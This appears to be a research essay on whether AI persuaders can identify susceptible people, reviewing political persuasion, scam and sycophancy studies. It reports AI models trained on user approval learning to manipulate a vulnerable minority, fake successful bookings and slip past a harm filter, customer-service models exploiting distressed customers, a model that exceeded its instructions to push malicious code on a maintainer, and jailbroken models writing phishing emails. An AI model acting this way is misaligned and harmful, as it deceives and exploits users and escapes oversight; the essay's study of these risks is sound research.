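A persuader approaching people for the first time also can't use its own log of past payments to choose whom to target. It would have to buy someone else's log or recognise susceptible people in some other way.

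## Can susceptible people be identified in advance?

Political scientists have long searched for voters who are unusually easy to persuade, and have mostly found that different groups respond alike. In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues that people move towards new political information by similar amounts, whatever their party or background. Democrats and Republicans remain far apart, but both shift a little in the same direction.

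For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context...*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, showing 49 campaign ads to about 34,000 people. On average, the ads barely changed voting intentions or opinions of the candidates. Large effects on a few viewers and almost none on the rest could have produced the same averages, so the researchers compared viewers of different parties, battleground states with other states, attack ads with positive ones, and early ads with late ones. None of these comparisons showed a large difference.

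If people respond to AI in the same way, a persuader who picks targets by party gains almost nothing. But comparing parties or other groups can only detect differences that follow the characteristics researchers recorded. The spread of opinions can reveal other differences, because it stays the same if a conversation moves everyone by the same amount. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. Among those who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions on a 0–10 scale rose by about 0.1. That suggests people moved by unequal amounts, but the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

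### Personal information adds little

The largest study of AI persuasion also offers little support for the fear that models will exploit personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They gave some models the participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with those details plus nine facts such as age, gender and party. In the third method, a separate model used all this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

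Across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). It never added more than one point in any of them. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, so personal information improved on that by about a twentieth. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
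| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts belief change (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| The same method applied to models already refined by their developers | 0.63 |

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* contrasts the small effect of personalisation with widespread concern about microtargeting, the practice of aiming messages at individuals or narrow groups. Earlier experiments found similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 wrote using each reader's data were no more persuasive overall than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that customised messages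 did better than a single generic one.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Poland, people who talked to the model supporting Karol Nawrocki favoured him 9.9 points more afterwards than people who talked to the model supporting his rival. Removing personalisation reduced this difference by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, while removing facts and evidence reduced it by 7.7 points.

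The evidence is not consistent. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a debate experiment with 820 participants in which GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponents. Its odds of changing their opinions were 81.7% higher than those of human debaters. That difference reflects both the benefit of the facts and any advantage GPT-4 would have had over humans without them.

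An unpersonalised chatbot can also adapt to what the person types. Conversations in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged seven turns, so even a model that started with no information about the person soon had some. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the part of tailoring's value that comes from knowing more at the start.

### Why weak tailoring does not rule out selection

Tailoring pays when different people respond best to different messages. Target selection pays when some people respond more than others to the same message. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example, in which half the population is trusting and half is wary:

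| Effect in points | Trusting people | Wary people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: factual argument | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Case 1: emotional argument | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Case 2: factual argument | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Case 2: emotional argument | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In case 1, the factual argument works best for everyone, so tailoring adds nothing, but talking only to trusting people raises the average effect from 10 points to 18. In case 2, matching the argument to the person doubles the effect from 5 points to 10. Everyone is then equally persuadable, so selecting whom to target adds nothing.

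The Science study by Hackenburg and colleagues makes case 2 look unlikely in politics, at least for the personal information they used. It provides much less evidence about case 1, because the personalised models received the same mix of people as the others and had to talk to all of them. A separate analysis is needed to determine whether those people differed in how far a given conversation moved them.

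### Searching for persuadable voters

Lin and colleagues looked for such differences with a causal forest, a method for estimating whom a treatment affects most. The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which splits participants by one characteristic at a time, such as being over or under 40. Each split is chosen to make the treatment's effect differ as much as possible between the two sides. Each branch ends in a small group of similar people, some of whom heard the case for one candidate and some the case for the other. The difference between these two sets of people in their later ratings estimates the effect on people of that kind. Averaging across the trees gives an estimated effect for any combination of characteristics.

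When a computer tries thousands of ways to divide participants into groups, some divisions will look important by chance. The team therefore built each forest using some participants and estimated the effects on others.

In Canada, the forest was given 19 characteristics, including age, income, religious belief and political interest. General trust in AI was the most important, and people with more trust shifted their views more. In Poland, age was the most important, and effects were smaller among older people. Importance here reflects how often and how early the trees divided people by a characteristic, so a characteristic can rank first even if the differences it predicts are modest. The team describes both analyses as exploratory.

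The Canadian analysis used the 766 people who had talked to the standard version of the AI, a sample that is large for estimating an average effect but small for comparing subgroups. The average effect was about 10 points, with a standard error of 1.3. If the researchers had split the sample in half, the effects in the two halves would have needed to differ by about 5 points, half the average effect, to be statistically distinguishable, so the analysis could have missed considerable variation in susceptibility.

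Some simpler comparisons did show large differences. Among Trump supporters in the American experiment who were not already certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Trump AI ended up 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. Among Trump supporters who had put their chance of voting at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI rather than the pro-Trump AI, the corresponding differences were 5.2 and 0.5 points.

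Any campaign could select targets this way just by asking people whether they plan to vote. Avoiding those who are already certain would roughly double its effect per conversation. The finding is only weak evidence about psychological susceptibility, though, because someone already at 100% cannot go higher.

Starting opinions also seemed to matter in an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The AI produced a gap of 14.8 points between 99 strong opponents and their comparison group, but only 5.6 points between the equivalent groups among 209 strong supporters. The difference between these gaps, about 9 points, is only just distinguishable from zero. The AI also argued for legalisation with opponents and against it with supporters, so the opponents may have heard a better case.

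### What traits predict in Talk2AI

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* makes a much stronger claim about individual differences. In the Talk2AI project, Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 Italians from a panel representative of adults aged 18 to 69. Of these, 814 completed all four weekly conversations and 770 remained after quality checks. Each week, participants had a ten-turn conversation with the same AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The software prompted them to question or correct the AI early in each conversation.

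After each conversation, participants rated on a slider how much it had changed their views. They reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. This last result does not fit the stereotype that gullible people avoid thinking.

The team's best model accounted for 34% of the variation in reported change (R² = 0.34). Its predictions were typically off by about 25 points on the 100-point slider, compared with about 31 points for guessing the average for everyone, so the model was informative but far from precise.

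Even that figure may be too high. Carrillo and colleagues chose the model's inputs partly by checking which combination gave the highest R², then reported performance on the same dataset. They trained the model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out, but they do not specify in their description of the method whether they kept all of a person's conversations in the same fifth. If they did not, the model could partly recognise a participant from details such as age and personality scores, and predict that person's rating in one week from their rating in another.

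A second analysis gave each participant a separate baseline. Participants' measured characteristics and features of the conversation, such as its emotional tone, explained 17.4% of the variation in reported change. Adding the personal baselines raised this to 55.4%. The differences between people were therefore consistent from week to week, but the questionnaires did not capture most of them.

Those consistent differences may not reflect susceptibility. Some people give high ratings on any scale, and people who trust AI may be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. Carrillo and colleagues themselves recommend treating the rating more as a sense of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting belief change. Participants' reported conviction in their original arguments mostly stayed high.

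The study also had no untreated control group. People who spend four weeks writing about climate change may revise their views even without an AI. Hewitt and colleagues could separate the AI's effect from such changes because they included people who talked about travel, and they measured opinions before and after the conversation. Without such a comparison, Talk2AI cannot show whom the AI persuaded. Its title claims even more, because "only" implies that the AI persuaded no one else.

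The result for trust deserves more weight than the rest, because trust in AI also predicted larger effects in the randomised Canadian experiment. But a person's trust score partly reflects what they have recently heard about AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people led to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10.

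Trust in AI may also fail to predict who will fall for a chatbot that poses as a human. Participants in the election study knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the victim of an automated romance scam believes they are talking to a person and so has no reason to consider their opinion of AI.

### When the action could be costly

Participants risk nothing by moving a slider, so tests that imitate fraud are more informative about how people respond to dangerous requests. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 older people by letter, email and telephone. The participants were about 86 on average and already belonged to a long-running study of ageing.

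Of the 644 participants, 441 (68.5%) did not engage with the caller, 97 (15.1%) engaged but expressed scepticism, and 106 (16.4%) engaged without expressing any. The sceptical group had the highest scores for cognition and financial literacy, while the unsceptical group had the lowest awareness of scams. Engaging was therefore not a sign of cognitive decline, and a fraudster who looked only for people with poor memories would have missed other important differences, such as awareness of scams.

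Engagement was still a useful screen. Of those who engaged, 52% went along with the agency without objecting, about 3.2 times the rate among everyone contacted (16.4%). Part of this difference is true by definition, because people had to speak to the caller before they could go along.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) got several commercial models to write phishing emails and sent a selection to 108 senior volunteers. About 11% fell for one. Because the sample was small, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The study had no younger group for comparison, so it does not show that age made anyone easier to deceive.

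An earlier phishing experiment by Heiding and others suggests that personal information may be more useful in fraud than in political argument. Of the people who received emails that an AI had tailored using information it found online, 54% clicked on a link, compared with 12% of those who received generic phishing emails. The emails differed in other ways, and the study had only 101 participants. But personal details can make the sender of a phishing email look like someone who knows the recipient, whereas knowing a voter's age does not make an argument about taxes any more true.

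Employers' phishing tests show how well past behaviour predicts later clicks. In the university study by Hydari and colleagues, targeting employees who had clicked on the previous email would give a lift of 1.6. That is useful to an attacker but far below the lift of 25 in the bank-caller example, and most recent clickers would still ignore the next email. If clicking on one email did not itself make an employee more likely to click on the next, a lift of 1.6 would imply that employees' chances of clicking had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around the average of 12%.

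### Who complies, and who changes

A person may be likely to do what a persuader wants and still be a poor target. Suppose a campaign can visit one of two groups of voters:

| | Would support the candidate without a visit | Would support the candidate after a visit | Effect of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal voters | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| Undecided voters | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

A model trained to predict who supports the candidate after a visit would recommend visiting loyal voters. Of these voters, 91% would support the candidate after a visit, but nearly all the visits would be wasted because loyal voters would have supported the candidate anyway. To find the people whom visits change, the model also needs data on similar people who were not visited. A causal forest uses such data, but Talk2AI lacked it.

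The distinction between people who act because they were persuaded and people who would have acted anyway matters less in fraud, where hardly anyone would pay without being asked. It matters more when an AI encourages people to do things they might do on their own, such as make a risky investment or stop taking a medicine.

Campaigns have had difficulty identifying undecided voters and even more difficulty persuading them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election. They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day had effects, but they faded. Campaigns also persuaded voters when the opposing candidate held unusually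 unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

The second exception is the best evidence that selecting voters can make a difference where the average effect is zero. But it combined careful selection with an unusually strong message, so it doesn't show how much selection contributed by itself. Selection also seems to have been expensive, since even campaigns with large budgets and detailed voter files rarely managed it.

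### What a persuader can learn beforehand

AI may remove much of that expense. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from online sources anyone can query. The agent matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a human would have needed to compile one was 30 hours. In one case, the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain name.

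A dossier is well suited to finding people who have something a persuader wants, such as a recently widowed homeowner or the employee who approves payments. In such cases, the persuader can choose a target without predicting susceptibility. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions during a cyber security challenge in summer 2026 and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer was an obvious target because they could accept changes, whether or not they were easy to persuade.

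Susceptibility is harder to look up. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews evidence that models can infer sensitive attributes from what people write, and extends the concern to personality traits inferred from chatbot conversations. But a persuader may infer someone's personality incorrectly, and even an accurate inference is a weak guide to susceptibility.

The Talk2AI figures give a rough idea of how much these errors might matter. Suppose people's tendency to comply follows a bell curve, and the 2% with the strongest tendency comply. Suppose also that measured traits predict this tendency as well as Talk2AI's measured characteristics and conversation features predicted reported change, and that the persuader approaches the 10% of people with the highest predicted scores.

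| What the persuader knows | Variation explained | Compliance rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| Traits inferred with considerable error | 4% | 4.3% | 2.1 |
| Traits measured accurately | 17% | 7.6% | 3.8 |
| Accurate traits and one earlier response | 35% | 11.4% | 5.7 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the inferred score and the accurate one. The last row is based on the consistency of people's ratings in Talk2AI, and would be too favourable if that consistency partly reflects how people use sliders. Even so, a low R² is not very reassuring, because accurate traits nearly quadruple the compliance rate in the table despite leaving 83% of the variation unexplained.

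### What a persuader can learn during the conversation

In this example, seeing how someone responded once is about as informative as everything in the questionnaires. Unlike a personality test taken last year, a response to an actual request also reflects the person's situation that day and the persuader's approach. But the persuader has to make contact first, which costs money and may alert the target or someone else.

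How long someone keeps talking may also indicate how susceptible they are. A referee who reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript that became the election study, suggested that people willing to continue a conversation may also be more open to persuasion by AI. The romance scammers described earlier seem to assume the same, since they drop people who rarely reply. Neither the referee's suggestion nor the scammers' practice is a measurement of this link, and a person may also keep talking because they enjoy arguing.

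Hackenburg and colleagues built a tool that comes closer to measuring it. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change from the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted belief change. This method produced the 2.32-point gain for open-source models in the earlier table.

A fraudster could use the same kind of prediction to decide whether to keep talking to a person, rather than what to write next. The Science study did not test this. A model that can predict which of 12 replies will work best on one person might still be poor at predicting which of 12 people is easiest to persuade. But both tasks would need the same training data: many conversations, each linked to a record of what the person did afterwards.

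## Can a model learn to single out vulnerable users?

Chatbot companies already have records of how people respond, because users can rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training a model on these ratings makes well-rated replies more likely. If a few users approve of replies that harm them, the model could learn to give harmful replies to those users and good ones to everyone else, without anyone intending it.

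Suppose people with a gambling habit ask a chatbot whether to buy more lottery tickets, and rate its reply out of 10. These ratings are invented:

| | Honest reply | Encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 8 | 2 |
| Users who want encouragement (2%) | 4 | 9 |

A model that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it prefers gets 8.02. That is only a tenth of a point higher than the honest model, so a company looking at average ratings would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm.

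Encouragement gains 5 points of approval with a user who wants it and loses 6 with one who doesn't. It therefore raises expected approval whenever the chance that the user wants it is above 6/11, or about 55%, even if the kind of user is uncertain. Herley's condition for a profitable scam is the same, except that the loss is wasted effort instead of approval.

### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) first showed that training can teach a model to single out vulnerable users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10.

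In each round, the team counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. It then trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process with new conversations. About 128,000 different opening situations ensured that the model could not succeed by memorising particular users. There were four settings:

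| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking system fails, but the user can't see the error | Pretend the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
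| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour. It appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme, although the original model had rarely behaved badly outside the advice setting.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Most people who confide in a therapy chatbot probably don't want it to encourage their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group that rewarded harmful encouragement and a group that rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

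Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. There was little sign that the effect weakened as the gameable group became smaller.

In a version where 10% of users were gameable, one simulated user was a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and wondered whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. Notes about him said he treated the chatbot's words as absolute truth, and the model urged him to take the drug. When the notes instead described users as independent, the model did not behave harmfully.

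The researchers had this model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it also included plans to manipulate them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but a developer who searched the reasoning for openly malicious plans would have missed most of the harm.

### Removing the label

Notes that describe someone as gullible almost reveal who will reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious cues. In one version, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

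Other versions had no notes. When users' messages contained fairly clear hints, the model again learned quickly. When the hints were faint, it struggled to tell the groups apart from a single message but had no trouble in a two-turn conversation. Finally, the team gave both groups identical opening messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable. The model learned to screen users by talking to them, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

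These follow-up experiments used equal numbers of gameable and other users, which makes selection much easier. If the model made errors at the same rates in a population with 2% gameable users, only about 7% of the people it harmed would be gameable. With the ratings in the lottery example, its harmful replies would then lose it approval, so training would push it to become more selective or to stop. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on the proportion of gameable users. Their experiments show that a model can find a 2% minority using clear labels, and that it can pick out gameable users without labels when they make up half the population. They don't show that it can find a 2% minority without labels.

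### Why standard benchmarks showed little change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They checked whether a model changed its answers to quiz questions when the user suggested an answer, and whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution became kinder when the user claimed to have written it. They also measured how often the models completed sentences with offensive text.

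Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

A quiz question contains no mention of an addiction and no sign that the person asking would welcome encouragement, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour. Asking more quiz questions wouldn't help. Even a test that used realistic therapy conversations could miss the problem if it sampled users at random, because a sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority. A tester would need to include such people deliberately.

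### Attempts to prevent the behaviour

The team mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did not reduce the harm much, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer while continuing to encourage addictions.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter was consistently best.

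In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

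### How much does the experiment show?

The researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harm, so the experiment shows what training may do if such people exist, but not how common they are. "Gameable" also has a narrower meaning than "susceptible to fraud". A gameable user responds to harmful advice with approval, but might still refuse to send money to a stranger.

Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. But all these models were much less capable than today's leading ones. A more capable model might be better at recognising gameable users, but it might also have stronger safety training. The therapy conversations in the main experiment had only one turn. Other experiments used conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not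 increase significantly.

Some details of the settings were unrealistic, such as booking systems that always failed. More importantly for target selection, the model could choose how to treat the people who wrote to it, but not whom to contact.

### Approval and harm in deployed models

A commercial model became more sycophantic after training on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy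 in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, most automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company said afterwards that it was adding one. But a general sycophancy test could still miss harm to a minority of users, as one did with the therapy model.

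This incident supports the first part of the mechanism, in which training on approval makes a model validate harmful ideas. It doesn't show that a model learns to single out vulnerable users, because OpenAI reported a general change in the model and did not compare how it treated vulnerable users and others.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful validation in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude to classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. In about one conversation in 1,300, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that government agents were following them. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300.

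The overall rate of severe distortion is low, but that alone doesn't rule out a rate as high as 23% among severely vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm was more common when users seemed more vulnerable.

That pattern doesn't show that Claude treated vulnerable people worse. Someone in crisis may be more likely to ask about a conspiracy, and Claude might have given the same reply to anyone who asked. Users often sought out the distortions and built on them. A single model also rated vulnerability and potential harm from the same conversation, so an unusually dramatic conversation could have scored highly on both.

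Ratings may still reward harmful validation. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted what they had done.

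Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like and helps developers decide what to reward in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite harmful validation. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of harmful ones. Raw thumbs-up ratings may therefore encourage harmful replies more than the mixture of signals developers actually use.

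### What memory adds

Williams and colleagues gave their model notes about each user, and many commercial chatbots now keep similar notes between conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without giving them information from these conversations.

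Short profiles drawn from the conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the effect may not depend on the individual, because invented conversations also made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout more agreeable. But mirroring of a student's political views increased only when models could infer those views accurately, so that effect does depend on knowing something about the person.

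How a system stores information also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy when systems extracted memories from past conversations than when models read the conversations directly. In *PersistBench* (2026), models repeated users' stored biases even when answering objective questions.

These studies measure agreement with users, not harm to vulnerable ones. But memory could make it easier for a model to single out vulnerable users, because a sign of dependence that someone reveals once would still be available in later conversations.

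### Comparing matched users

To test whether a model treats vulnerable people differently, researchers can give it the same question from users who differ in only one respect. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way in 540 invented customer-service situations. In one, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without hidden instructions from the airline, one model recommended the refund every time. It changed its advice when the instructions told it to promote the voucher, and when the customer said money was extremely tight, the model used this as a reason to take the voucher.

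The team paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." It then compared how much the hidden goal increased the share of replies that used each customer's circumstances to pressure them. Across nine open-source models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for their counterparts. The team found no clear difference for customers who had nobody to talk to, and the models were slightly less likely to exploit a lack of knowledge than a claim to be knowledgeable.

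Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money worries in this way. For the newest Gemini model tested, the differences were about 20 points. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the company's preferred option in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4 mini was less likely to use customers' circumstances against them when they were short of money. Giving a model a sales target therefore does not inevitably lead to this behaviour.

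The study provides strong evidence that models tailor their replies to customers, but weaker evidence that they select whom to target. It measured how often replies used customers' circumstances as leverage, and that rate could differ between vulnerable and other customers even if a model pushed both groups equally often. Jiang and colleagues also analysed single replies to invented customers, so they don't know whether real customers would have complied. And the models were following a company's hidden goal, so the results don't show that they had learned from users' approval to exploit people.

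Treating vulnerable users differently can also protect them. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) found that models' replies scored six to eight points higher on safety when the models had a description of a user with an eating disorder. Without it, they sometimes gave ordinary diet advice that could be dangerous for that person. But models can also be too cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), some completed fewer harmless tasks once they had personal information about the user. A useful test therefore has to measure whether different treatment helps or harms people, not just whether it occurs.

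Researchers have observed deployed models validating users in harmful ways, some harmful conversations receiving higher approval, and commercial models exploiting vulnerability in tests. None of these studies shows that a deployed model learned from real users' ratings to treat a vulnerable minority worse. A developer could test for this by comparing a model's replies to matched users before and after training it on ratings.

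### Who does the targeting?

When a user tells a model whom to target, a person has already made the selection, as the operators of the Cambodian dating scam did. The model may be able to recognise and refuse such a request, and the company may find evidence of it in its records.

A model may treat some users differently from others without receiving a malicious request it could refuse. Williams and colleagues produced this behaviour through training. The customer-service assistants are a mixed case, because the company gave them a goal but, in the basic version of the test, did not tell them to exploit anyone's distress. In both cases, the users come to the model, so it doesn't have to find them.

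An agent that chooses whom to approach has a harder task because it has to find people, get their attention and risk someone reporting it. One such agent was a model that, during AISI's testing, tried without authorisation to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project.

Training on feedback could in principle produce this kind of selection too. If a company gave an AI sales agent a list of customers and rewarded it for each sale, the agent could learn to call people who find it hard to say no. Williams and colleagues' model could not choose whom to contact, because it could only answer people who wrote to it.

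## Do laboratory tests overstate the risk instead?

Some researchers think that laboratory results make AI look more dangerous than it is, because participants in a persuasion test have agreed to read the messages and expect payment for doing so. Outside the laboratory, anyone who gets an unexpected message from a chatbot can delete it, and getting people to read a message is one of the hardest parts of persuading them. If these researchers are right, a model's average effect on volunteers may greatly overstate its influence on the public, even if a few susceptible people are affected much more than the average.

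### Captive audiences and cheap requests

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments in which AI models urged UK adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, so AI can change what people do as well as how they answer survey questions.

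The persuasive AI had little effect on a more tedious task. In the first experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. None of the actions required participants to risk their savings or health. The researchers caution that the actions required little from participants and that they had paid people for their attention. They suggest that finding an audience may be the main obstacle outside a study.

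The petition experiments suggest that persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. In the second experiment, telling the models to use information about the issue in their arguments was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Opinions moved most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who already supported it. A test of attitudes could therefore overstate or understate what an AI can get people to do.

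### What it costs to start a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step. In their two experiments, with 10,417 people, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. In the first, both raised support for offering undocumented immigrants the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

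The team then estimated what each method would cost in a real campaign, counting anyone whose opinion changed lastingly as a persuaded voter. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the team used 1% to be cautious. That reduces a five-point effect to 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. At 5 cents a viewing, each persuaded voter would cost $100.

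The researchers bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including running the model. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific reduced it to $48.

These prices do not show that chatbots are more cost-effective, because Chen and colleagues cut the videos' effect to 1% of its laboratory value but left the chatbot's at 100%. At the experts' median of 14%, the videos would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. The team acknowledges that its chatbot estimate may be too favourable, since people from Prolific engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people who came through Meta.

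The low response to the advertisements is more solid evidence, because the team observed it directly. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A political group might get a lower response, because people tend to respond more readily to a university. Prolific is too small to add many more, with about 110,000 active users in the United States. Chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

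Models have become more persuasive since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Each conversation therefore has a larger effect, but only on people who start one.

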